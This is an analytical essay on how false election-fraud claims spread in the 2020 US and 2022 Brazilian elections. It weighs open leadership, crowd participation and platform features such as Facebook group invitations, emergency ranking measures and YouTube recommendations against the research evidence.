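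People with few followers rarely reach many readers with such posts, so they tag bigger accounts and hope for a repost. The bigger accounts choose what to pass on and tell their readers what it means. In September 2020, for example, a local television station reported that mail, apparently including absentee ballots, had turned up in a ditch in Greenville, Wisconsin. The Gateway Pundit, a far-right news site, copied the report and added four sentences, claiming in the first that Democrats were stealing the election. Nobody had evidence of a political motive. Twitter users, including Eric Trump, posted or reposted the article nearly 25,000 times, and the White House press secretary eventually mentioned the incident in a public statement.

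Leaders complete the cycle by repeating the claims, which makes the original prediction look correct. In late October a television interviewer challenged Hogan Gidley, a Trump spokesman, over his fraud claims. Gidley answered that local stations everywhere were showing ballots in trash cans and ditches.

Nobody has to direct this process, and people who take part can gain a great deal. One woman had 345 Twitter followers when the pandemic began and 86,000 by 10 November 2020, when she tweeted that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan. She asked others to check whether anyone had voted under their former names. Within hours, a Republican congressman and several famous commentators had reposted her, and Ali Alexander of Stop the Steal broadcast her accusations live. She gained nearly 30,000 followers in 13 hours. No evidence for her story emerged, and Twitter suspended her.

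### Sharpiegate, hour by hour

The claim about felt-tip pens shows the cycle most clearly, because researchers collected tweets about it as it grew. Election officials in parts of Arizona recommended Sharpie pens because the ink dries quickly and does not smear the scanners. The ink bled through the paper, but machines rarely rejected a ballot for this reason, and officials counted the rejected ones by other means.

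At 6:31 a.m. on election day, 3 November, a Chicago voter with few followers tweeted that the machine had trouble with his ballot. Nobody responded. Half an hour later, a conservative media personality in the city with 22,500 followers told voters to bring their own pens. Her tweets on the subject drew 578 retweets and quotes that day. In Arizona, a voter posted a picture of a stained ballot at 7:17 a.m. and asked whether this was "Electioneering?" The post got 19 retweets.

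Shortly before nine that night, Arizona time, an activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman said that officials were forcing people to use Sharpies and that this invalidated their votes. The video has since had more than four million views. At 9:20 p.m. Fox News projected that Biden had won the state, and at 11:14 p.m. a conservative activist with 41,500 followers tweeted "FRAUD IN ARIZONA". Twitter suspended that account two hours later. By then another user had embedded the video in a tweet that eventually got about 18,000 retweets and quotes.

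An Arizona woman with a small following quoted this second tweet at 11:50 p.m., tagged the White House press secretary and begged somebody to listen. Her tweet got almost 9,000 retweets. She later read a correction on a local news site and deleted her posts, which a paid operator would have had little reason to do. Five tweets accounted for half of the overnight growth, and three of them came from people with few followers.

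Well-known figures took up the claim the next morning. At 9:51 a.m. Matt Schlapp, a veteran Republican operative, wrote that the pens could have cost Trump "huge numbers" of votes. Both of Trump's adult sons also helped spread it. Between 10:00 and 11:30 a.m. the story drew more than 80,000 tweets, more than in the previous 24 hours combined. On 5 November the Fox host Maria Bartiromo listed the pens alongside three other supposed irregularities. Eric Trump quoted her about ten minutes later and called on the FBI to act.

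The Election Integrity Partnership counted 822,477 tweets about Sharpiegate, including hundreds that mentioned a friend whose ballot had been "cancelled" because of a Sharpie. These voters had seen in an online database that their postal ballots were cancelled, which happened automatically when someone chose to vote in person. Protesters gathered outside the counting centre in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and repeated the story.

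Sharpiegate reached the president's family and lawyers, and other claims reached Trump himself. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders* (2020) traces one to 15 September, when the Detroit News reported that more than 400 overseas ballots from Michigan named the wrong running mate for Trump. The article attracted little notice. A day later the right-wing site Breitbart published a version that blamed the state's "Democrat" secretary of state and mentioned that she had endorsed Biden. Pro-Trump influencers and the White House aide Dan Scavino shared it, and the activist Charlie Kirk suggested that the error was deliberate. Trump then retweeted Breitbart's link and said that officials had misprinted the ballots "illegally and on purpose".

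The claim about Dominion's voting machines was much bigger, with more than seven million tweets. It grew out of a mistake in a software update in Antrim County, Michigan, which officials quickly corrected. According to Just Security, Donald Trump Jr. took it up first. His father then tweeted about Dominion 24 times between 6 November and 15 December.

### How few accounts did most of the work

To measure who spread such claims, analysts at the Election Integrity Partnership watched social media from September 2020 and took tips from election officials and civil-society groups. They opened a ticket for each case, 639 in total, and two people classified every ticket. Less than 1 percent had any link to foreign interference. The team then grouped the larger and more urgent cases into 153 incidents, searched 859 million election tweets, and found about 22 million about those incidents.

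Only 21 accounts qualified as leading "repeat spreaders", meaning that they had written tweets with over 1,000 retweets each in at least ten incidents. All of them supported Trump, and 15 had the blue check mark, which then meant that Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity. Their tweets about the incidents received roughly 5.7 million retweets, a third of the total for influential right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts received about a ninth as many retweets as right-leaning ones, often for corrections.

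The threshold limits this list to accounts with large audiences. The Partnership's pre-election study is a better measure of concentration because it set no such threshold for its overall count. It examined 43 misleading stories about voting that more than 600,000 users had tweeted about. Posts by 35 of those users received over half of all the retweets.

In *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization* (2022), Kennedy, Wack and colleagues built a larger, labelled dataset from reports of the same kind. They linked tweets to 456 stories and marked the 307 that cast doubt on the election. According to Just Security, the full dataset holds over 49 million tweets from 1 September to 15 December 2020, of which 44.8 million concern the doubt-casting stories. The paper reports that 98 of the top 100 repeat spreaders supported Trump. Biden's supporters also shared misleading stories, mostly about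 the Postal Service, but far fewer.

Of the 35 highest-ranked accounts, these seven had the most retweets:

| Account | Doubt-casting stories with a tweet above 1,000 retweets | Retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 16 | 2,286,540 |
| Eric Trump | 17 | 463,353 |
| James O'Keefe, founder of the activist group Project Veritas | 13 | 452,749 |
| The Gateway Pundit | 21 | 408,586 |
| Charlie Kirk | 9 | 394,231 |
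| James Woods, actor | 24 | 363,349 |
| Donald Trump Jr. | 16 | 357,766 |

The seven received 60 percent of the retweets that went to all 35 accounts, and Trump alone received 29 percent. But the 35 accounts' 7.8 million retweets equal less than a fifth of the tweets about these stories, so most of the tweets were not retweets of these accounts. Some were questions and corrections, which Kennedy and colleagues included on purpose.

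Abilov, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *VoterFraud2020*, found tweets through search terms instead of reports. They started with the phrase "voter fraud", added hashtags that often appeared with it, removed the irrelevant ones by hand and collected matching tweets from 23 October to 16 December. They gathered 7.6 million tweets and 25.6 million retweets by 2.6 million users. By comparing their retweet counts with the totals Twitter displayed, they estimated that they had about 60 percent of the relevant material.

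An algorithm then sorted users into communities by who retweeted whom. About 860,000 users fell into a community that mostly disputed the fraud claims, and nearly as many fell into four communities that promoted them. Nine of the ten most retweeted tweets among the promoters were Trump's. Hendrix adds that Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had worked for Trump's campaign, was the second most retweeted, after Trump.

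The crowd in this dataset was also very active, however. One community of promoters, in which QAnon believers were common, made up 18 percent of the users in the retweet network and wrote 68 percent of all the tweets. This fits the participatory account well, since a few famous people wrote the posts that spread furthest while hundreds of thousands of others wrote most of the tweets.

The pictures in the tweets also suggest that a picture's popularity depended more on whether someone with an audience posted it than on how many accounts did. The most retweeted picture among the promoters appeared in only 15 original tweets, while another appeared in more than 1,000 tweets but was not among the three that promoters retweeted most.

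Elected politicians also spread the claims. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, compiled nearly 2,000 pages of public posts that 102 Republican colleagues made in the three months after the vote. Many of the posts contained false claims of fraud.

These datasets cover Twitter far better than any other platform. They include almost nothing from private Facebook groups, and the Partnership warns that it found most of its cases on the platforms that were easiest to search.

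### Bolsonaro and Brazil's Congress

The first stage of the cycle also occurred in Brazil, where Bolsonaro had predicted fraud for years. In *The Insurrectionist Playbook*, Bastos and Recuero (2023) examined how he and Brazil's legislators talked about the election. The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos had collected 728 public statements by Bolsonaro from August to December 2022, and Bastos and Recuero judged 122 of them to be attacks on democratic institutions or attempts to present his opponent as a threat to the nation.

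The largest group, 54 statements, warned that the left endangered the family and Christian values. Another 27 called the courts or the press corrupt, and 22 were about communism. Only ten attacked the voting system directly, and two threatened or justified a coup. Bolsonaro seems to have put much more effort into telling supporters why a Lula victory would be intolerable than how it would be rigged. The first message could still prepare people to reject the result.

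The monthly totals rose from 25 in August to 32 in September and 65 in October. Bolsonaro went quiet after his defeat, and Bastos and Recuero found just one such statement in November.

The researchers collected 208,217 tweets posted by more than 450 members of Brazil's Congress between August 2022 and January 2023. They searched for terms such as "fraud", "stolen", "voting machine", "army" and "intervention", and read the 1,815 tweets that matched. Of these, 87 cast doubt on the election, and another 100 both cast doubt on it and supported a military coup, openly or by implication. About 12 percent of the members posted at least one such tweet. Fraud claims increased steadily during the campaign, while appeals for a coup peaked at the end of October, around the time of Lula's victory.

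Bolsonaro's core allies kept making fraud claims throughout, but the Centrão, a loose bloc of parties in his coalition that trade their votes for funds and government posts, stopped in early September. Bastos and Recuero think the coup may have failed because the political establishment withdrew its support, though they acknowledge that their counts cannot prove a cause.

The evidence for this idea is thin. Only 187 tweets qualified, fewer than one in a thousand, and the study classed only 31 members of the lower house as Centrão, so a handful of tweets could have produced the September drop. A keyword search would also miss coded invitations like the one to "Selma's party". Still, the figures suggest that Brazilian legislators spread the claims on Twitter much less than their American counterparts did.

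### Promoters abroad

With Bolsonaro nearly silent, the Argentine marketer Fernando Cerimedo made the most influential fraud claim of the Brazilian dispute. Cerimedo ran a right-wing news site and later worked on Javier Milei's presidential campaign. In a YouTube livestream on 4 November 2022, he claimed that Lula had done suspiciously well on older voting machines and that only the newest model had been properly audited. The TSE replied that the older machines had also been audited.

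#BrazilWasStolen began to trend about an hour after the broadcast started, with the traffic described in the previous section. The order of events favours the view that open leadership mattered most, because a named man made the claim before the hashtag took off. It doesn't settle who pushed the hashtag afterwards. The website registered under the same name that day also suggests that someone had prepared more than a broadcast.

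Eighteen days later, the Liberal Party filed a petition against the older machines. It used a different argument from Cerimedo's but made the same distinction between old and new models. The president's own party had thus backed a claim from a livestream, much as Trump's campaign used American supporters' stories in its lawsuits.

Several Americans who had promoted the claim that the 2020 US election was stolen did the same for Brazil's 2022 election. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, said on his *War Room* show that Lula had stolen the election, and urged Bolsonaro not to concede. Ali Alexander encouraged Brazilians to protest in the streets. Bolsonaro's son Eduardo, a member of Congress, travelled to the United States after the runoff and met Trump. All of them acted in public, and their English-language posts gave Brazilian supporters the impression that powerful foreigners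 were on their side.

### The disinformation group before the Supreme Court

In February 2025 Brazil's prosecutor general, Paulo Gonet, charged 34 people over the attempted coup. He placed seven of them in a group he accused of spreading false claims about the voting machines and attacking institutions and officials online. Five were current or former army men and one was a federal police officer, Marcelo Bormevet. The seventh, the engineer Carlos Rocha, headed the institute that the Liberal Party hired to examine the machines before filing its petition.

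According to the prosecution, Bormevet and the soldier Giancarlo Rodrigues used the resources of the national intelligence agency, where both worked, to look for damaging material on opponents. They then passed false stories to people who published them on social media. Other members of the group circulated Cerimedo's material or stirred up online attacks on military commanders who would not join the plot.

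The defence lawyers asked for acquittals. They argued that the prosecution had not connected each man's conduct to a coup, and that some of the men had only forwarded messages in private conversations. Rocha's lawyer said that his client had done technical work for a party and had never alleged fraud.

On 21 October 2025 a five-judge panel of the Supreme Court convicted all seven by four votes to one. The judges accepted that the group had spread disinformation to prepare the ground for a coup, and Moraes, who led the case, rejected the argument that this was free expression. The sentences ranged from seven and a half years, for Rocha, to 17 years. Luiz Fux, the dissenting judge, voted to acquit everyone because he thought nothing they did could have brought down a government. The federal police had also recommended charges against Cerimedo, but Gonet did not bring any.

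The conviction for organising disinformation establishes that officials secretly supplied some of the stories that others published openly. It does not measure how far the disinformation spread, and the case did not depend on that.

### What open leadership does not explain

Retweet counts show whose tweets spread, but not who reposted them. Tom Fitton of Judicial Watch, for instance, ranks third in Kennedy and colleagues' list of repeat spreaders, with 140,259 retweets. He was also at the centre of one of the rapid-retweet stars. Some of his retweets may therefore have been automated or prearranged, even though he posted openly and had a large genuine following.

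By 10 January 2021, Twitter had suspended 3.9 percent of the accounts in Abilov and colleagues' data, and those accounts had made about 24 percent of the retweets. Many of them had promoted QAnon, which does not prove they were fake. Even if all the suspended accounts were fake, other accounts made about three-quarters of the retweets, though Twitter may have missed some fake accounts among them.

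Brazil is harder for this view to explain. Trump kept repeating his supporters' claims until the day of the attack, but Bolsonaro largely stopped speaking after the runoff, and the claims still continued for two months while the camps outside the barracks stayed full. Cerimedo, the Liberal Party and the Defence Ministry's ambiguous report may have sustained the claims in his place, or his supporters may no longer have needed a leader to repeat them. The research on Congress cannot show which explanation is right, because it covers legislators' tweets and most of the organising took place in chat groups.

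## The view that platform features did the spreading: groups, recommendations and search

Most people who joined a Stop the Steal group on Facebook did so after another user invited them with a tool that Facebook had built to help groups grow.

Researchers and former employees who blame the platforms think groups, recommendations and search mattered more than who ran the accounts. Bots, politicians and ordinary users all rely on the same software to bring their posts to strangers, and the company can change that software overnight without banning anyone. The argument is about unpaid placement, which includes invitations, suggestions, ranked feeds, search results and trending lists, but not paid advertisements.

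### How each feature selects what people see

When someone joins a Facebook group, that person's news feed, the ranked list of posts on the front page, starts to show the group's posts among those of friends. One click can therefore lead to months of posts from the group. People come to a group through a member's invitation, a list called Groups You Should Join, a search, or a shared post. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a 2022 draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack, reproduces a Facebook chart of these routes. Groups gain many of their members in their first days, and invitations are a major source of new members.

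Facebook's software ranks the feed largely by how likely a user is to react to each post. This can also influence what politicians write. In 2018, according to the staff draft, parties across Europe complained to Facebook that since a change in the ranking, angry attacks on opponents had been reaching more people, so they were posting more of them. Chains of shares can carry a post far beyond its author's friends. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021) cites a Facebook data scientist who found that nearly half the views of a doctored video that made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seem drunk came from such chains. The data scientist estimated that limiting them would cut political misinformation in links by a quarter and in photos by half.

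YouTube suggests videos on its homepage and beside whatever the viewer is watching. Brasil de Fato quotes the company's explanation that its system uses clicks, viewing time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. First-time visitors have no history, so the system has to rely on what is popular and on which sources YouTube considers reputable. *Recommending instead of taking down* (Santini, Salles and Mattos, 2023) cites a YouTube executive's statement that recommendations account for 70 percent of the time people spend watching.

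A search box matches the words a person types with the names and contents of groups, posts and videos, and may suggest how to complete the query. Trending lists show terms whose use is rising quickly, so a burst of posting can bring a slogan to people who don't follow anyone posting it, as happened with #BrazilWasStolen.

### What Facebook's internal report found

In March 2021 a Facebook task force posted a report on Stop the Steal to the company's internal message board. BuzzFeed News revealed the report in April, in *Hindsight Is 20/20*, and published the full text after many Facebook employees lost access to it.

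The first Stop the Steal group existed for 22 hours and 23 minutes. According to Facebook's figures in the staff draft, it gained 361,292 members in that time, who wrote 7,334 posts and 206,196 comments. When Facebook deleted it, copies appeared, and at their peak almost all of the fastest-growing groups on the platform were part of the movement.

The task force found that 67 percent of joins came through invitations. Of the users who invited anybody, 0.3 percent sent 30 percent of the invitations, and each of these *super-inviters* had invited more than 500 people. (The staff draft and Michigan Public both call them 0.3 percent of members, which greatly overstates their number.) The top group had 137 super-inviters, 88 of whom administered other Stop the Steal groups, which suggested to the task force that they were cooperating. Another sign was that by early January, half of all users who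 had invited more than 100 people had been in contact with one another during the previous month through messages, tags or reactions to posts.

BuzzFeed News' first article gave a more dramatic version of these figures, saying that 137 super-inviters had invited 67 percent of the members of the biggest groups. The full text doesn't support this. The 67 percent includes members invited by anyone, not just by super-inviters, and the 137 are the super-inviters in a single group. The task force did not say how many members those 137 recruited.

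If people accepted super-inviters' invitations as often as anyone else's, super-inviters brought in 30 percent of the 67 percent of members who joined by invitation, or roughly a fifth of the whole movement. The real share may be lower, because many of the people they approached evidently did not want to hear from them. In the top group, 73 percent of super-inviters had more than half of their friend requests rejected.

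Even a fifth is a large share for so few people, but most of the growth came from others. A third of the joins came from people who had received no invitation, and 82 percent of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. The task force warned against discounting this "organic growth". It also wrote that it had struggled to show coordination across hundreds of groups and pages because authentic users had adopted and promoted the movement, which did not depend on a few actors.

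Supporters of the platform explanation can count small batches of invitations as well as large ones, since all of them went through Facebook's tool. But people have always brought friends to political meetings, and the tool explains how they did it so quickly but not why they wanted to. Groups on other subjects are better evidence that the tool mattered, because anger about Trump's defeat cannot explain the mass invitations in them. Facebook had already seen groups that opposed pandemic lockdowns grow rapidly through mass invitations. In groups that spread false claims about vaccines, 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations.

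### Suggestions, invitation limits and break-glass measures

Facebook's staff had worried about automatic suggestions for years. In 2019 one of them created an account for a fictional woman, Carol Smith, a 41-year-old conservative mother in the South, and had it follow Fox News, Trump and some conservative humour. Michigan Public reports that Facebook suggested more partisan groups within two days, including one called "Lock Hillary Up!!!!", and a QAnon page within a week. This was a single account, but the staff draft also gives platform-wide figures. Groups that Facebook later removed for breaking its rules accounted for 14.6 percent of the displays of political groups on its suggestion list, compared with 0.8 percent of the displays of other groups.

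Suggestions can't explain much of Stop the Steal's growth, however, because Facebook had largely switched them off. It stopped suggesting groups less than 21 days old on 4 October 2020 and political groups in the United States on 20 October, and later made both changes permanent. The software it used to identify political groups missed up to 35 percent of them in some tests. But the age rule did not depend on that software, and the first Stop the Steal group lasted less than a day. If the rule worked as described, the group's members came through invitations, links, searches and shared posts.

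That makes Facebook's limits on group invitations more important. In October it capped them at 100 per person per day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250. While the Stop the Steal groups were growing, it also set a limit of 30 per hour for some users who were adding very recent friends to very new groups. The task force judged that the limits helped only somewhat and that the groups still grew substantially. According to the committee's staff, super-inviters got around the limits by using several accounts, which Facebook's rules forbid.

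Accounts differ on how long the daily cap lasted. Michigan Public reports that Facebook kept its invitation limits after the election. The staff draft cites Facebook's list of dates and says the company lifted the cap on 16 December because it was slowing the growth of groups. If the draft is right, the cap ended three days before Trump called his supporters to Washington.

In February 2021, Facebook studied the effect of its lower limits on group invitations. The limits had cut accepted invitations by 16 to 29 percent but total joins by only 3 to 5 percent, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes its analysts cared about most. These averages are a poor guide to the effect on Stop the Steal, because most ordinary groups have nobody who wants to invite 100 people in a day. The analysts noted that the cap had stopped 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group from sending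 more invitations on 4 November, and 250 the next day, which they called anecdotal evidence that it slowed problematic groups. This evidence is the closest thing to a test of whether limiting group growth would have contained the movement, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

The cap was one of 63 *break-glass measures*, temporary emergency limits that Facebook had prepared for the election. Most of those in this table changed how widely the software distributed posts:

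| Measure | Start | End | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments frozen in groups with many hateful or violent comments | Late October | 1 December | After the attack |
| Posts ranked lower the more likely they were to incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | After the attack |
| Posts with keywords about voter fraud ranked lower | 5 November | 30 November | 6 January, for new false claims |
| Users who repeatedly shared debunked claims ranked lower | 5 November | 3 December | 14 January |
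| Reputable news ranked higher, poor sources lower | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January |

Facebook preferred ranking posts lower to deleting them because its detection software was so often wrong. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break a rule, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software flags. At 95 percent precision, the setting for automatic removal, Facebook's hate-speech detector had a recall of about 1 percent. Raising recall to even 10 percent would have lowered precision below 25 percent, so more than three out of four deletions would have been mistakes. Ranking let Facebook match the penalty to the likelihood of a violation, so the software lowered a post's position by 10 percent if it estimated a 10 percent chance that the post broke the rules.

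People who hold the platforms responsible can point to the effects of some measures. Facebook attributed a drop of roughly 42 percent in views of misinformation in groups to its measure against repeat sharers. But its analysts noted on the same slide that misinformation's share of all views in groups had stayed flat, so total views must have fallen too, and the measure may explain little of the drop. Facebook also stopped giving extra visibility in the feed to posts from groups it would not recommend, which cut views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4 percent.

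By early December Facebook's metric for violent incitement had returned to its pre-election level, and the company switched off at least 34 of the 63 measures. It restored many of them during and after the attack on the Capitol. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) describes engineers in California adjusting these controls while the crowd was inside the building. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, told NPR (republished by Michigan Public) that the measures the company needed had stayed in place well into February. He said the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible for the violence.

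### Why Facebook missed the network

Facebook had no rule against claiming that an election was stolen. It made an ad hoc decision to remove the first Stop the Steal group because members were calling for violence. Moderators had to wait for each successor to collect enough violations of other rules before they could act against it. The company acted against 43 of 321 Stop the Steal groups that appeared by the end of November.

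Moderators judged each post, page and group separately. The task force found that single posts and comments mostly broke no rule, even when hate and threats surrounded them. A rally announcement, for example, is harmless by itself. But BuzzFeed News reported that nearly 43 percent of the movement's groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89 percent of all political and social groups.

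Facebook's usual ways of detecting problems also worked poorly in these groups. Its software had trouble classifying groups less than two or three weeks old, and members rarely reported posts, probably because they agreed with them. Administrators kept backup groups ready and moved members to them when a group was deleted. Ali Alexander chose his words carefully and used Facebook's Stories, which disappear after a day.

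After the attack, the task force examined the connections between users instead. Of the 6,450 people who used the most language denying the election result, 4,025 had exchanged messages or reacted to one another's posts. The task force then added the people around them who used similar language, and found that 77 percent of this larger group were connected. It called the group an information corridor. Members of the group posted about a third more hate speech and incitement than the wider community.

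These connections show that the movement was cohesive, but not that anyone was directing it, since people who share a cause talk to each other. A reviewer working through one item at a time could not have seen the connections. Facebook's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour did not help either, because it applies to people who hide their identity, and most of the administrators did not hide theirs.

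Some people at Facebook had wanted to study election denial on the platform sooner. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team responsible for elections, proposed a working group on the flood of posts denying the result. He later wrote that his superior, Guy Rosen, had refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Brian Fishman, who ran the company's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee, as a reason for caution, that the movement held a "genuine, misinformed view" and that a ban would have silenced a large part of the American right, including publishers and politicians.

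Deleting groups had some effect. On 8 January BuzzFeed News still found 66 active Stop the Steal groups, but the largest had 14,000 members, a small fraction of the number the first group had gained in a day.

### Rules and algorithms on Twitter and YouTube

The committee's staff concluded that poor moderation and inconsistent policies had contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms, though they thought the algorithms mattered too. This counts against the popular idea that algorithms led ordinary people step by step into extremism, but it is compatible with the broader view that the companies' decisions about invitations, reach and enforcement let the claims spread.

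The staff draft is a judgement based on interviews and company documents, with no measurements for comparing the two causes. It is also unfinished and openly critical of the Republican Party. Its detailed evidence about the companies is more useful than its ranking of causes.

On 6 November 2020, Twitter permanently removed "Stop the Steal" from its search results. The next day it began to reduce the visibility of accounts that repeatedly broke its rule on election misinformation, and it did this to more than 2,500 accounts in the first week. Twitter estimated that reducing the reach of labelled tweets and hashtags cut views of them by 40 percent in election week and by about 80 percent by mid-December. If those estimates are right, Twitter could greatly change what people saw without removing the accounts. Even so, "Stop the Steal" remained one of the top hashtags among the suspicious accounts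 that Bot Sentinel tracked in the week before the attack.

Trump's followers could see his tweets without using search or trending lists. Between 8 November and 6 January, Twitter labelled 102 of his tweets, and only its chief executive or chief legal officer could approve stronger action against his account. Around the election, the company had put a harsher warning, which readers had to click through, on 456 tweets by various users. It stopped applying that warning on 7 November, when news organisations called the race.

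Former members of Twitter's safety team told the committee that they had also drafted a rule against coded calls for violence, such as "locked and loaded". They said Del Harvey, the vice president in charge, blocked it, arguing that the phrase could refer to self-defence. After Trump's tweet of 19 December, the team saw users reply that they were "locked and loaded" for a civil war in Washington, but had no rule that clearly covered such replies. Twitter told the committee that it had included the policy in its guidance after the election, but a former employee disputed this under oath. On either account, the problem was a decision about rules rather than the design of a feature.

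YouTube adopted a rule against claims of election fraud only on 9 December, after the deadline for states to certify their results. The rule did not apply to videos already on the site, and until 7 January the company removed new videos that broke it without penalising the channels. It took down more than 2,000 videos between 9 December and the attack.

In 2019, YouTube changed its recommendations to show fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. The company said Americans then spent 70 percent less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It also told the committee's staff that it kept no data on views of these videos by subject, such as election fraud, so nobody outside the company can check how well the change worked during the dispute.

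The staff ran their own test with ten videos about election fraud, five from right-wing channels and five that they considered neutral. They collected the videos that YouTube listed as related, then the videos related to those. Nearly 60 percent of the 100 most recommended channels were right-wing or far-right when the staff started from the right-wing videos, compared with 10 percent, none of them far-right, when they started from the neutral ones. The test used only ten videos, and the staff classified the channels themselves. Within those limits, it suggests that YouTube gave more of such material to people who were already watching it and rarely led others to it.

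The academic studies that the staff reviewed mostly found that viewers of extreme videos often chose them on purpose, and that many arrived through links on Facebook, Twitter and other sites. This helps explain how YouTube could dominate the shared links about Stop the Steal without its recommendations being the main cause. Users of other platforms linked to its videos as evidence, and those videos stayed available because YouTube was late to introduce its rule on fraud claims.

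The committee's investigators also identified the Facebook accounts of more than 300 people charged over the attack. Most of these people read political falsehoods more than they wrote them. Together they belonged to over 1,700 groups, and some belonged to hundreds. The investigators did not compare them with Trump supporters who stayed at home, so the figures show heavy exposure but not that the groups led people to take part in the attack.

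Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since loosened its rules. *An Alert to the World* (Michelotti, 2025) describes its decision to drop fact-checkers and relax its automated filters, changes that go against the staff's diagnosis.

### Search results in Brazil

The platform explanation is harder to apply to WhatsApp in Brazil. WhatsApp had no ranked feed or recommended videos, so people had to forward claims or share invitation links themselves. The evidence from Brazil therefore concerns other services, mainly Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

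Shortly before the runoff of 30 October 2022, SumOfUs published tests of search and recommendations on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the Anchorage Daily News, SumOfUs researchers opened dummy accounts, searched for the Portuguese words for "ballot", "intervention" and "fraud", and counted the results. For "intervention", five of the seven groups that Facebook suggested wanted the army to step in. For "fraud", five of seven questioned the integrity of the election. On TikTok, five of the top eight results for "ballots" were further search terms such as "rigged ballots". SumOfUs also said that 60 percent of the content that Facebook and Instagram recommended in its tests contained misinformation about the electoral process.

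SumOfUs is a left-leaning campaign group, not a research institute. Common Dreams (2022) reports that on the day of publication the group's activists projected onto a London station near Meta's offices a picture of Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, setting fire to the Brazilian flag. The tests were also very small. With seven groups, different results for two of them would have turned a majority into a minority.

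The choice of search terms is another weakness. By October 2022 "intervention" was a slogan of people who wanted a coup, so a search engine that only matched names would find their groups. The same applies to "fraud". The TikTok result is stronger evidence, because a voter might search for the neutral word "ballots" to learn how voting works, and the suspicion came from the platform rather than the user.

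Meta's spokesman answered that since 2 October the top results for election terms had directed people to information from the Brazilian authorities. He said Meta had removed several suggested keywords that might lead to misinformation, and that about 30 million people had clicked on its election labels. TikTok's spokeswoman pointed to the company's election guide and its investment in safety teams, and did not dispute specific findings.

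Campaigners later claimed more than the tests had shown. In a statement after the Brasília attacks, carried by Common Dreams (2023), they said that Facebook and Instagram had directed "thousands of users" from basic election searches to groups that challenged the vote. Dummy accounts can show what a search returns, but not how many real people made the same search or joined a group afterwards.

### YouTube and Jovem Pan

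NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, ran a larger set of tests to see which news channels YouTube's homepage showed to Brazilians when the site had no information about them. NetLab was especially interested in Jovem Pan, an old radio company that had become the country's leading conservative media group and openly supported Bolsonaro. Jovem Pan had more than 40 YouTube channels and carried the president's weekly broadcasts. Some broadcasts that YouTube removed from Bolsonaro's own channel were still available on Jovem Pan's.

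For each test, a researcher opened YouTube's homepage without logging in, using a private browser window so that earlier viewing would not affect the result and a service that simulated a random location in Brazil. The researcher then noted which news sources appeared and in what position. The team counted only channels in YouTube's category of informative content, which covers sources that YouTube considers reliable (Laranja, 2022, *Recommendation on YouTube*).

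The team made 18 visits in the first round, from 23 to 30 August 2022. Brasil de Fato reports that Jovem Pan appeared on the homepage in 14 of them and had the first suggested video in 55 percent of them. Its channels appeared 25 times in all, followed by the news portal UOL with 16, while CNN had eight. The most recommended video was an interview in which Bolsonaro praised his government and attacked Lula, who had appeared on the country's main television news the evening before.

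Santini and colleagues extended the experiment to 205 tests over the election period and concluded that YouTube had systematically favoured Jovem Pan. They think YouTube's suggestions may have worked like an endorsement, because the company had promised to recommend trustworthy sources. YouTube had named Jovem Pan as a reliable source on its website, and Google had reportedly financed the group with an initial 300,000 dollars. Brazilian broadcasters must follow rules on the treatment of candidates that do not apply to YouTube's homepage.

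This is the best evidence from Brazil that a platform gave one side free prominence, but it concerns a partisan broadcaster rather than fraud claims as such, though Jovem Pan often made them. Few regular users see the homepage that a logged-out visitor sees. Jovem Pan was also extremely popular on YouTube and published through dozens of channels, so a system that simply promoted popular news would have shown it often. NetLab could not see YouTube's criteria for promoting videos, and its tests cannot distinguish popularity from deliberate preference. YouTube told Brasil de Fato that less than 0.5 percent of viewing came from recommendations of videos that nearly broke its rules. This reply does not answer the complaint, because YouTube treated Jovem Pan as a trusted source.

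In November 2022, after the election, YouTube stopped Jovem Pan from earning advertising money on the site, citing repeated violations of its policies. YouTube advertising had provided about a fifth of the group's revenue. The group tried without success to get the income back by deleting old videos that critics had accused of spreading disinformation and hate speech.

The University of Exeter's *Network of channels tried to saturate YouTube with pro-Bolsonaro content* describes a study of searches for political videos. Using a Mozilla Foundation (2023) browser extension that records YouTube's recommendations, several dozen volunteers collected more than 1,200 videos through keyword searches and at least 30,000 that YouTube recommended. The researchers, from Exeter and the Brazilian organisation Instituto Vero, concluded that a network of channels had coordinated to flood the recommendation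 system with videos favourable to Bolsonaro. On this evidence, YouTube's software was partly responding to organised producers, much as organised inviters had used Facebook's invitation tool in the United States.

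## Whether the flagged accounts were fake or only enthusiastic

The method used to identify the rapid-retweet network in the US dispute relies only on what each account did and when, so it cannot distinguish an automated account from a devoted follower of Lou Dobbs. Researchers need further evidence to call such accounts inauthentic.

### What the US Twitter study assumes

Vishnuprasad and colleagues inferred inauthenticity from the fact that the theories behind the accounts' hashtags were false. They cite earlier work that separates coordination from inauthenticity and accept that some coordination is harmless, but they only "posit" that the coordination they found was harmful. They have no evidence about who ran the accounts.

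The borrowed "promoter" labels show what an account shared, not who ran it. Promoters also made up 83 percent of the rapid-retweet network, barely more than their 81.5 percent share of all labelled users. If both figures are shares of labelled users, people who disputed the fraud claims made up the other 17 percent of the network and 18.5 percent of labelled users overall. If quick retweeting were a sign of fakery, opponents of the claims would have run fake accounts at nearly the same rate as promoters. More likely, very active users of all opinions retweet quickly.

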